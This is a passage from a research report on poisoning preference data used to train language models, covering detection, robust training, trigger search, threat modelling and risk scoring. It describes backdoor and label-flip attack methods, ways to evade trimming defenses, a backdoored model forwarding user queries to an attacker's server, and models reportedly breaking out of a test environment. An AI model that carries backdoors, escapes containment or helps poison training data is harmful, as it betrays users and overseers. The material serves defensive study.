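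### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI includes training data and model weights among the critical assets its security program protects. It also lists confidentiality, integrity and availability among its aims. Keeping a preference dataset secret protects its confidentiality but not its integrity, because someone with permission to write to it can still add poisoned pairs.

OpenAI's framework is much more specific about protecting weights than preference data. The company encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them in detail and can require several people to approve access. It also screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and has outside auditors assess its security. Some of this would help protect preference data, particularly against an intruder or a hostile engineer. But it is unclear from the framework whether the screening covers the thousands of contractors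 who label data through vendors, and none of the listed measures is specific to preference labels. OpenAI calls its list non-exhaustive, so it may have such controls without publishing them.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a fuller account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers of protection: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access and can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

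The summary mentions no control on the integrity of training data, though the news article may have left some out. The safeguards it describes respond mainly to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. They are meant to contain a dangerous model, but data controls have to keep poisoned records out of training. Isolation doesn't do this, because a training run learns from flipped labels just as readily offline as with internet access.

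The two problems overlap when AI agents can edit data or code. 日本時事新聞 reports that models OpenAI releases to its own staff can access the company's Slack, source code and internal systems. OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models at this stage and generally requires staff using its coding tool to run an automatic review of risky actions. Those measures could catch an agent changing labels or the program that loads them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using its strongest models to search for ways out of its isolated systems. A similar test could have a model try to alter a preference record without setting off an alarm.

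OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and the initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misbehaving models. A convincing safety case would also need to explain who could change the reward model's training data.

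A developer could publish much of that explanation without releasing any pairs. It could report how many people judge each pair, the largest share of labels from any one source, and whether anyone can edit a label after the vote. OpenAI published comparable details about InstructGPT in 2022, including how many labelers it hired, how it screened them and how often they agreed with each other.

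## Detecting poisoned pairs and training reward models that resist them

After assembling a dataset, a developer can still look for poisoned pairs, search the trained model for a backdoor, or train in a way that limits the damage. Detection is difficult because the usual warning signs also appear in clean preference data. Honest labelers often disagree, and safety data is meant to contain harmful prompts. Poisoning is also hard to detect by testing the reward model, because it barely changes the model's accuracy on ordinary pairs.

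### What a relabeled sample can find

The simplest check is to draw pairs at random, ask trusted reviewers to label them again, and examine the disagreements. If an attacker has flipped the labels on 0.5% of a dataset, the lowest rate Rando and Tramèr tested, a random sample of 1,000 pairs will contain about five flipped labels. If reviewers disagree with a quarter of honest labels, close to the 27% disagreement among InstructGPT's labelers, they will dispute about 249 honest labels and four flipped ones, so fewer than 2% of the disputed labels will come from the attacker.

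Reviewers couldn't detect the attack from the total number of disputes either. A clean sample would produce about 250 disputes and the poisoned one 252 or 253, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 14. Reviewers would have to relabel roughly 120,000 pairs before the expected difference reached twice the typical chance variation, and Rando and Tramèr's whole dataset had 42,500.

Relabeling works much better on a suspicious group of pairs. Suppose reviewers relabel 20 pairs that all contain the same word. They would normally dispute about five labels, but about 15 if an attacker had flipped all 20. Flagging words with 12 or more disputes would catch 96% of such attacks and wrongly flag only about one ordinary word in a thousand. The hard part is knowing which word to check. Testing 10,000 words would take 200,000 judgements and still produce about nine false alarms.

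### Using a clean reward model to narrow the search

A reward model can relabel an entire dataset for very little money, but the developer needs one that the attacker hasn't corrupted. The developer could train one on a small set of pairs labeled by its own staff. Using the previous version of the reward model is risky if it was trained on data from the same vendor.

Such a model is no better than a person at judging a single pair. Rando and Tramèr's clean model agreed with the human labels on about 73% of held-out pairs. On 42,500 pairs with 212 flipped labels, a similar model would disagree with about 11,400 honest labels and 155 flipped ones. But a program can group these disagreements by word. The secret word would stand out because the model would disagree with about 73% of the labels on pairs containing it, compared with 27% elsewhere. A trigger based on topic or tone is harder to find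 this way, because someone first has to think of grouping the pairs by it.

Grouping by annotator gives a weaker signal. An attacker who poisons 212 of their 2,000 pairs would have about 638 disputed labels, while an honest annotator would have about 540. That difference is nearly five times the typical chance variation. But honest annotators also differ in care and taste, and those with sincere minority opinions would also have high counts. A high count is therefore a reason to read an annotator's labels before drawing any conclusion.

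Deleting every pair whose label disagrees with the clean model would probably stop a backdoor planted with flipped labels, because the remaining triggered pairs would all match that model's preferences. It would also delete more than a quarter of the honestly labeled pairs, including every one that could have corrected the clean model's mistakes.

The same filter would catch fewer poisoned pairs if the attacker wrote good answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that clean reward models preferred the slanted answers to poor ordinary ones 58% of the time on Anthropic's data and 80% on Reddit data. Combined with their results for the other kinds of poisoned pair, these figures suggest that the filter would miss just over half of the poisoned pairs in the Anthropic data and about 60% in the Reddit data.

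### How well detectors have worked

Baumgärtner and colleagues say that their poisoned pairs are difficult to detect, but they base this on how closely the slanted answers resemble the originals in meaning and wording, and they don't report running a detector. One of their own measurements gives some reason to doubt the claim, because the mix of words in the slanted answers differed from the mix in the preferred answers about two to three times as much as the mix in the rejected answers did. Every poisoned pair also mentioned the target, so a simple count of company names might have revealed Pfizer in at least 2,000 of about 46,000 pairs. A real attacker could make this harder by using fewer pairs or a company that people already discuss often.

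They also tested two possible defences. One of them, switching to a smaller reward model, did not reliably help. The attack worked as well as before on the Reddit data, and on Anthropic's data only the attacks that planted criticism became much weaker.

For the other test, Baumgärtner and colleagues took a policy trained on poisoned SFT data and a poisoned reward model, then used a clean reward model to select among its answers. Early in training, the clean model rarely selected answers that mentioned the target as the attacker wanted, but it did select them once most of the policy's answers were like that. They therefore recommend getting SFT data and preference data from different sources. The test is only an approximation, because they didn't train the policy on the answers the clean model selected. It also doesn't cover the opposite case, a poisoned reward model with clean SFT data. They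 infer that this attack would probably succeed only if the clean policy already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers.

*The Alignment Illusion* ran detectors on its poisoned image preferences. They flagged pairs with unusual reward scores, for example where the preferred image scored unexpectedly low. At a 5% false positive rate, the best detector caught only 8.6% of the poisoned pairs. If 500 of 100,000 pairs were poisoned, the developer would discard almost 5,000 clean pairs to remove 43 poisoned ones.

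A more targeted approach examines the reward model's internal activity. *SAFER* does this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into features that people can often interpret. Features related to safety can help a developer choose which pairs to remove, but an attacker with access to a similar reward model can also use them to choose which labels to flip. *SAFER* demonstrates both uses.

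### Searching a trained model for its trigger

If poisoned pairs escape detection, the developer can search the finished model for a string of text that makes it misbehave. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the best public test of this, a 2024 competition. The organisers used poisoned RLHF data to plant a different secret string in each of five copies of Llama 2 7B. Contestants had to find a string for each model that, when added to any request, made the model's answers as harmful as possible. They received a clean reward model to measure the harm.

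The score, which is the sum of the average rewards from the five models, is 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, about 91% of the drop that the real triggers produce. The runner-up scored −29.7, finding one trigger exactly and missing only the final exclamation mark of another.

Both teams took advantage of the five models having started from the same base. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. The teams expected poisoning to change the numbers for the trigger's tokens more than usual, so they looked for the tokens whose numbers differed most between the models. In four of the five models, this narrowed about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62, few enough for the winning team to search by trial and error.

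A real developer would have a harder task than the contestants. To make the backdoors strong, the organisers had poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate that Rando and Tramèr needed. They also told contestants that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that developers seldom have several copies of a model poisoned with different triggers. The third-placed team didn't compare models and got about 65% of the way to the real triggers, although it used harmful answers from an earlier poisoned model to guide its search.

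A developer could make its own comparison models by training one on each vendor's data. If only one vendor had been compromised, the model trained on that vendor's data might show the same unusual changes. This would require several extra training runs, and nobody has tested whether it works at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

Finding a harmful string doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model. For one model, the winning team found a string that caused more harm than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. Even random strings lowered the average reward of another model from 2.8 to −0.5. A developer should fix such weaknesses anyway, but it would have to trace the string back to the training pairs to prove poisoning. Attacks that promote a brand have no secret string to find, so testers have to ask about the right brand.

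### Correcting for a known share of false labels

Robust training aims to limit the effect of false labels without identifying them. One method is rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024 for random labeling errors. It modifies the DPO loss, but the correction also works with the reward model loss because the two losses have the same form.

In the earlier example, answer A leads B by one point. The loss is 0.31 if the record says people preferred A and 1.31 if it says they preferred B. The correction works as follows:

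1. The developer chooses ε, the share of labels assumed to be flipped. Suppose it is 0.3.
2. For each pair, the program calculates the loss for the recorded label and for the opposite one.
3. It combines them: corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × recorded loss − ε × opposite loss] / (1 − 2ε).
4. A record favouring A now has a loss of −0.44, and one favouring B has a loss of 2.06.
5. If people really prefer A and a random 30% of the records are false, the average is 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, exactly the loss from a clean record.

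This correction works only if every label has the same independent chance of being flipped and the developer knows that chance. An attacker violates the first condition by choosing which labels to flip. If every pair containing a secret word is mislabeled, no true labels offset the false ones. The correction then strengthens the false labels too, because it increases the difference between the two losses from 1.0 to 2.5. Setting ε at 0.005, to match an attacker who controls 0.5% of the data, would avoid this problem but would hardly change training.

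### Results against deliberate label flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence against attackers who choose which labels to flip. It gives each pair an impact score, based on how different its two answers are, that measures how much a flipped label could change training. Flipping the label doesn't change the score. The developer estimates the largest number of labels an attacker could have flipped, K, and removes the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not they look suspicious. A variant also adds a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

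The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Reddit and flipped 30% of the labels, which Yang and colleagues describe as a severe stress test. The random attack was equally likely to flip any label. The high-impact attack flipped the pairs with the highest scores. The targeted attack used a method from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* to push the policy toward one the attacker had chosen. The figures below measure how far the policy was from the one ordinary DPO learns from clean data, so lower is better.

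| Training method | Clean data | Random flips | High-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO cut the damage from random flips by three-quarters but made the targeted attack almost four times as damaging, even though the researchers gave it the correct flip rate. Trimming did best against the high-impact attack, but only because the attack and the defence used the same ranking, so trimming removed every flipped pair. In the targeted attack, trimming removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and, on its own, did slightly worse than no defence. Most of the improvement against that attack came from the penalty, which also reduced how much the policy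 learned from clean data.

None of these attacks was adapted to the defence, because Yang and colleagues chose which labels to flip before applying each training method. An attacker who knew about trimming could flip pairs whose impact scores fall just below the cutoff. The researchers' mathematical guarantee covers this attacker too, because it holds for every possible set of up to K flips. Under the guarantee, the surviving flips can change each training update by at most K × s / (N − K), where N is the number of pairs and s is the highest impact score left after trimming. This limit does not include the harm done by removing honest pairs.

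The guarantee applies to a simplified policy that adjusts weights on fixed features of the text, much like the reward model that Kusaka and colleagues analysed. Yang and colleagues also tested a small neural network, and trimming with the penalty again helped at 30% flips, but they have no guarantee for that network. They didn't train a separate reward model.

At more realistic poisoning rates, the penalty can do more harm than the poisoning. In smaller tests on three datasets with 5% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO ended up 0.010 to 0.015 from the clean policy, while the versions with the penalty ended up 0.023 to 0.039 from it.

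The experiments also provide little evidence about backdoors, since the measure averages over ordinary prompts and none of the attacks used a trigger. If pairs containing a secret trigger word have typical impact scores, removing the 0.5% of a dataset with the highest scores would remove only about one of 212 such pairs. *The Alignment Illusion* objects to robust training more generally, arguing that penalties can shrink the bias an attacker plants without reversing it, and that reinforcement learning can then amplify what remains.

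### When every label is correct

All of these methods assume that poisoned pairs have false labels. In clean-label poisoning, the preferred answer is better, so reviewers who relabel the pairs will agree with the attacker's labels. A screen for harmful content can also miss these pairs, because they don't have to look harmful.

In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) demonstrated clean-label poisoning on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one test, they wanted the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Their poisoned pairs used photographs of Biden and correctly marked an answer naming him as better than one naming Trump. They altered only the pixels, each by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale.

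To choose the alterations, Jian and Yang calculated which change to the model's weights would make it confuse the two men. They then adjusted the pixels until training on the Biden pairs would push the weights in nearly the same direction. Once the developer trains on those pairs with DPO, the attacker doesn't need to alter any image shown to the finished model.

With 2% of the preference data poisoned, about 250 pairs, a 2-billion-parameter model identified Trump as Biden in 80% of new photographs. It called red traffic lights green in 98% of cases. Making it call red cars blue required poisoning 5% of the data and worked 67% of the time. The same pairs without altered pixels had almost no effect. Flipping labels instead gave similar success rates (84%, 98.5% and 64%), so keeping every label correct made little difference to the attack's success.

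The attack assumes that the attacker can inspect the exact model that training starts from. This is realistic when a developer fine-tunes a model that anyone can download, but much less realistic when a company trains its own private model. Images designed for the 2-billion-parameter model also worked on three others, with success rates of 12.5% to 59%. An attacker who has to guess the starting model can therefore still do some damage, at least when the guess is reasonably similar to the real one.

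Jian and Yang tested several defences. Randomly cropping or resizing the poisoned images often meant the attacker needed more of them, but the attack's success rate still reached about 90% in the Trump test with 3% of the data poisoned. JPEG compression largely stopped the attack on car colours but not the other two attacks. When the best filter for unusual images flagged 10% of the data, it found 13% of the poisoned images, slightly more than the 10% expected from flagging at random.

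The researchers used standard image-similarity measures and an AI model to judge how noticeable the image changes were, so it is uncertain whether human reviewers would miss them. If a poisoned image comes from a public collection, a developer could compare it with the original and find the altered pixels.

The study used DPO and did not train a reward model. The method also doesn't carry over directly to text, where an attacker can't change a word by an imperceptible amount. The closest equivalent is well-written praise for a company. To find it, a developer has to look for what the preferred answers have in common, not for wrong labels.

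## Writing and scoring a threat model for a particular pipeline

No defence works against every attacker, so a developer has to decide which attackers to plan for. A threat model records that decision, and it is most useful when it is specific enough for a colleague to show that part of it is wrong.

### What to write down

Grosse and colleagues describe the standard academic version, which covers the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. Fendley and colleagues propose a fuller scheme for language models, with four choices the attacker makes (such as the trigger) and six measures of the result (such as persistence through later training). None of the ten covers who the attacker is, how they got access or what they would gain. For preference data, a defensible threat model needs seven entries:

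1. Who the attacker is, and which account or role gives them write access.
2. What they want, and why poisoning is a sensible way to get it.
3. Which parts of a record they can change: the prompt, the answers, the label or all three. The entry should also cover deletion, which Fendley and colleagues call understudied. Someone who deletes the honest pairs on a subject increases the weight of their own pairs without adding any.
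4. What share of the data they control and how many pairs that is, both overall and on the subject they care about.
5. What they know about the other pairs, the model and the training method.
6. Which checks their pairs must pass.
7. Which training follows, and where its prompts come from.

The table applies these entries to two published attacks. The second column covers Sanderson and colleagues' attack on PPO, and the third covers the image attack in *The Alignment Illusion*, in the version that keeps every label correct.

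| Entry | Sanderson and colleagues | *The Alignment Illusion* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and access | Unnamed adversaries at third-party data sources; route unstated | A contributor to a crowdsourcing platform; access is a premise |
| Aim | Harmful answers after a trigger; benefit unstated | Images of a chosen subject after a trigger; benefit unstated |
| Parts of a record | Prompts and labels, plus answers in the SFT data | Prompts and images, but not labels |
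| Share and count | Up to 5% of pairs, or about 2,125; whether one person could supply them is unstated | No figure in the threat model |
| Knowledge | Separate attackers know nothing of each other; knowledge of the victim's training is unstated | The reward model's design, and full access to the open model underneath it |
| Checks | None before training | Test questions with known answers, trust scores and filters; AI judges untested |
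| Later training | Stated in detail, up to PPO | None after the poisoned stage |

Neither threat model includes a motive for the attack. That is normal for a paper about whether an attack can work, but a developer who copies either threat model will leave out the motive too.

*The Alignment Illusion* describes a second attacker, who also controls the labels but has no access to the victim's models. The attacker who can't change labels needs much more knowledge to compensate. A developer should therefore take the access, knowledge and success rate of a single attacker from a paper, rather than combine one attacker's success rate with the other's limited access.

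### What poisoning offers over the alternatives

Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers weigh costs against benefits and act only if the benefit is larger. The relevant benefit is whatever poisoning adds to the attacker's next-best option. A rough formula for the value of an attempt is

p × V − C − q × L

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth, C is the cost, q is the chance of getting caught and L is the resulting loss.

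Suppose an annotator wants a chatbot's help with malicious code and could either search for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training, or poison the preference data. All the numbers here are assumed. The help is worth $10,000 to the annotator. Searching for a jailbreak costs $200 of the annotator's time and has a 50% chance of working, so its expected value is $4,800. Poisoning has a 5% chance of working and costs nothing extra, since the vendor pays for the hours, but it carries a 10% risk of losing $20,000 in future work, so its expected value is −$1,500. Poisoning would match the jailbreak only if the access it gives were worth $136,000.

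The annotator could also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. The result may be less capable than the best commercial model, but the annotator can run it privately and nobody can withdraw it. Testing a jailbreak or a fine-tuned model can be done the same day, whereas it may take months to learn whether poisoning worked. Poisoning is therefore usually a poor choice for someone who only wants forbidden answers.

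Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to change what other people see, because a jailbreak affects only the attacker's own conversation and a private fine-tune affects only those who use it. Such an attacker could instead use advertisements, fake reviews or web pages written for chatbots to read. The advantage of poisoning over these is that users may take a slanted answer for the model's own judgement.

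Lasting hidden access is the other strong motive. An intelligence service might want a backdoor past the safeguards of a model that another organisation runs and that the service can't fine-tune. Someone would still have to get the trigger into a prompt, perhaps through a document the model reads. An attacker who can do that could first try hiding ordinary instructions in the document. The backdoor is worth the extra effort only if those instructions fail or stop working after each update.

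*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* illustrates what an attacker could do with such access. After reinforcement learning, Claude Haiku 4.5 forwarded users' queries to the attacker's server on about 73% of prompts containing the trigger and about 7% of others. When the server's replies promoted a brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B copied the text during training, and the share of new questions on which it mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%. Claude refused to copy the advertisement but still forwarded the queries, so its safety training stopped only the more visible abuse. The attacker poisoned SFT data, so SFT poisoning is another alternative to weigh against preference poisoning.

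Some attackers don't weigh effort against gain. The contractor who said they picked the worst answers on purpose gained nothing except, perhaps, satisfaction. Sabotage takes almost no extra effort for someone already doing the job, so they may do it even with little to gain.

### A small team with a public dataset

Suppose a small company builds an assistant that advises shops on which software to buy. These details are assumed:

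- The team starts from an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and trains it with DPO, with no later training.
- It merges six public datasets into 60,000 pairs, of which 3,000 (5%) come from a little-known uploader.
- One employee reads 100 pairs chosen at random.
- The assistant has 20,000 conversations a month.

**Access.** The uploader can write prompts, answers and labels without a login at the company. There are no known cases from which to estimate how often such an uploader is hostile, so the range of one in a thousand to one in a hundred is an assumption.

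The uploader has enough pairs to match the published attacks on DPO, whether the share of poisoned pairs matters or their number. Those attacks planted a backdoor by poisoning from 1.5% to about 5% of the pairs, chosen at random, which would be 900 to 3,000 pairs in this dataset. The experiments themselves poisoned roughly 640 to 2,100 pairs.

**Survival.** The policy trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model, and no clean training stage follows. But results vary greatly between models, so the attack could still fail. We assume that a secret-word backdoor works 50% of the time with 900 pairs and 80% with 3,000.

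**Detection.** The employee has to see an odd word at least twice to notice that it repeats. There is a 44% chance of this if the attacker poisons 900 pairs and a 96% chance if they poison 3,000. If an employee who notices the repetition realises what it means half the time, the small attack goes undetected 78% of the time and the large one 52%.

If we count both survival and detection, the small attack has a 39% chance of succeeding unnoticed and the large one 41%. If the employee's chance of recognising the pattern is between 20% and 90%, and the attacker picks the better size, the chance of succeeding unnoticed is between 30% and 65%. Including the guess about hostile uploaders lowers this to between 0.03% and 0.65%.

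**Payoff.** The backdoor is nearly worthless, because anyone who wants harmful answers from this model can download the same starting model and fine-tune it. Promoting a product is more tempting. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoning a topic raised the rate of the unwanted behaviour by 6 percentage points in one model and 29 in the other. If 2% of conversations, or 400 a month, concern the kind of software the attacker sells, similar increases would produce 24 to 116 extra recommendations a month. If each is worth a dollar, an attacker who spent $1,200 preparing the dataset would need between 10 months and more than four years to recover the money.

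If 100 similar companies use the dataset, the attacker recovers the cost within about two weeks. The team is therefore an unlikely target on its own but could easily be one of many victims. A popular dataset is more worth poisoning, although more people may also notice the poisoning.

The easiest response is to drop the unknown source, which would remove 5% of the data. A program that compares word counts between the six sources would probably also expose a secret word, though not a slant toward one product. The team should reconsider if it ever lets the assistant open customer records or issue refunds, because an attacker could then use a backdoor to get at those records or refunds, which no downloaded model would allow.

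### A large developer with a vendor

The second pipeline is harder to poison. Again, the details are assumed:

- A vendor's 1,000 annotators label a million pairs, with three randomly assigned votes on each. Users wrote the prompts and models wrote the answers.
- Honest annotators are wrong 25% of the time, independently of one another.
- The vendor stores the majority labels and delivers them in 25 weekly batches of 40,000 pairs. It also supplies SFT data.
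- The developer trains a reward model, runs PPO on fresh customer prompts, and then trains on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards and no internet access.
- One pair in a thousand concerns the attacker's target, a well-known company.

A threat model should distinguish three attackers by their access: an ordinary annotator, a person who rents 40 accounts, and an intruder with a stolen login who can edit one weekly batch before delivery.

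**Quantity.** The dataset has 1,000 pairs about the company. Honest voting would leave about 156 of them with the wrong label.

| Attacker | Control | Wrong labels about the company |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 0.1% of votes, on about 3 of the 1,000 pairs | About 157 of 1,000 |
| One person with 40 accounts | 4% of votes, with a majority on about 5 of the pairs | About 191 of 1,000 |
| Intruder who only flips labels | 4% of final labels, including about 40 of the pairs | About 190 of 1,000 |
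| Intruder who can also rewrite prompts and answers | Any of the 40,000 pairs in the batch | About 2,156 of 3,000, if they rewrite 2,000 pairs |

One annotator achieves nothing. Forty accounts reduce the better answer's lead from about 1.7 points to 1.4, which is still comfortable. An intruder who only flips labels does no better, because a single batch contains few pairs about the company. Only an intruder who can write new pairs reverses the reward model's preference, and 5% of one batch is enough to do it. For this aim, a well-supported no to the quantity question therefore rules out the other three attackers.

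**Survival.** The remaining intruder would struggle to plant a secret word, because the customers' prompts won't contain it. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that poisoning the vendor's SFT data as well might get around this. A slant that promotes the company avoids the problem because it doesn't need a secret word. No test at this scale has been published, so the chance that the slant reaches the policy is assumed to be between 20% and 50%.

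The last stage probably won't help the attacker or the defender much, since its checks ignore the company's name. The amplification in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* requires a model that can contact the attacker's server during training, and this pipeline's model has no connection. The effect also has limits, since an SFT checkpoint with only 2% poison never developed the behaviour.

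**Detection.** Relabeling 1,000 random pairs would turn up about two of the intruder's. Counting pairs by topic would work far better, because a batch that normally contains 40 pairs about the company would contain about 2,040. A patient intruder with access to every batch could spread the pairs across batches. I assume a 30% to 80% chance that the attack goes unnoticed if nobody counts topics.

**Payoff.** A company that wants more recommendations can buy advertisements without risking prison. A criminal with a vendor's login can steal data and demand a ransom, as the gang that claimed to have Mercor's files appears to have intended. The intruder most likely to prefer poisoning is one who can't openly buy the result, such as a government that wants slanted answers about itself to reach millions of people.

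If there is a 1% to 5% chance each year that someone gains this kind of access, and a 1% to 10% chance that such a person wants to poison data, multiplying these by the ranges for survival and detection gives a yearly risk of 0.0006% to 0.2%. The top of that range is more than 300 times the bottom. Access and intent account for a factor of 50, and survival and detection for a factor of less than 7. Better information about break-ins would therefore narrow the estimate more than better poisoning experiments would.

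Even the highest figure is small, but reducing it is worth some money when a model has hundreds of millions of users. Having annotators enter votes directly into the developer's own platform would shut this intruder out. The verdict on rented accounts also depends on tasks being assigned at random. If annotators could choose their tasks, one person with 40 accounts might corrupt all 1,000 labels.

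### Errors that change the answer

Some common mistakes would have changed the results of the two examples. One is multiplying probabilities that come from different attacks. In the small team's case, the large attack is more likely to work (80%) and the small one is more likely to go unnoticed (78%). Multiplying those gives 62%, but no single attack has that chance of both working and going unnoticed, because the extra pairs that make the backdoor stronger also make it easier to spot.

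Multiplying the probabilities works when each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. The developer tried to estimate them this way but may have got one wrong. People who break in specifically to poison data are probably more skilled than the average intruder, so their chance of success should be higher.

Another mistake is to treat the rate from an experiment as a threshold. *SAFER* quotes 0.5% for a DPO backdoor and 0.3% for label flips, but both rates came from conditions that favoured the attacker. A developer who reads them as minimum doses might dismiss an attacker who controls only 0.2% of the pairs, but every pair on some obscure subject, or overreact to an annotator who labels 1% of the pairs but can't choose which.

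Assessing each stage separately can make a pipeline look safe when it isn't. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion". If one team reviews the SFT data and another reviews the preference pairs, both may correctly report that poison in their stage would fail by itself, while nobody considers the vendor that supplies both. It is safer to organise the review by attacker and list everything each one can reach.

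Finally, a break-in at a vendor gives an attacker more control over the data than one bad annotator has, or even 40. In the developer's case, the person with 40 accounts casts 4% of the votes, but those votes are scattered at random and usually outnumbered. The intruder controls 4% of the finished records and can choose what to write in them.

### Testing a published scoring method

Security teams often want a single score to rank poisoning against other threats. The most familiar is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws out of ten. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) lists the factors CVSS uses to measure how easily someone could exploit a flaw, including the complexity of the attack and the privileges it requires.

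The privileges an attacker needs, which the CVSS scores, are relevant to preference data. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, scored an attack that wastes a language model's computing power and found that its rating rose when the attacker no longer needed high privileges. But the CVSS has no entry for how many training records the attacker controls. OWASP, a software security organisation, is developing a scoring system for AI and announced a new version in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), but it covers the risks of AI agents, not training data.

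*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a closer match, a method designed for attacks on machine learning, including backdoors. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one type of attacker. Each answer becomes a number between 0 and 1, and multiplying the relevant numbers gives a feasibility score. The method then combines this score with the attack's success rate in published papers and the harm it would do.

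The table applies the multiplication to the two pipelines. All the values are assumed, and the questionnaire's remaining factors are set to 1.

| Factor | Small team, hostile uploader | Large developer, one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of changing training data | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ease of changing labels | 1 | 0.75 |
| Weakness of data checks | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ease of finding similar data | 1 | 0.5 |
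| Knowledge of the model | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ease of entering the trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0.006 |

The order is right, but the gap of nearly 50 times is less convincing than it looks because the scoring doesn't directly measure how much of the data an attacker controls. If the uploader supplied 30 pairs instead of 3,000, they would make up 0.05% of the dataset, far below the rate in any of the successful DPO attacks, but none of the answers would change and the product would still be 0.28. The annotator's score would also stay the same with 40 accounts, unless the owner decided that this made the data "easier" to change.

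Shapira and colleagues then take the logarithm of each product and rescale the results so that the most feasible attack on a system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. If poisoning were the most feasible attack on both pipelines, it would get 1 on both, and the gap in the table would disappear. You can therefore use the scores to rank threats to one system, but not to tell which of two systems is safer.

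The formula for harm also seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies (1 − severity) for each kind of damage, so a severity of 0.9 gives a factor of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.8. Shapira and colleagues say the result should rise with severity, so they probably meant to subtract the product from 1. Anyone who programs the formula as printed will rank the most harmful attacks lowest.

Using the published success rates repeats two of the earlier errors. Each rate depends on its paper's assumptions about the attacker, and 56% of the publications in the collection concern computer vision. For a system with several models, Shapira and colleagues suggest scoring each model separately and merging the lists. That would miss an attack that requires poisoning both the policy's SFT data and the reward model.

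Their own evaluation is encouraging but doesn't address these problems. Three experts gave the method an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across six real systems, including a malware filter and a program that ranks product reviews. None of the six was a chatbot, and the experts judged the method's rankings without first producing their own. The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring might catch an attacker who sends too many. For preference data, the equivalent question to add is how many pairs an attack needs.
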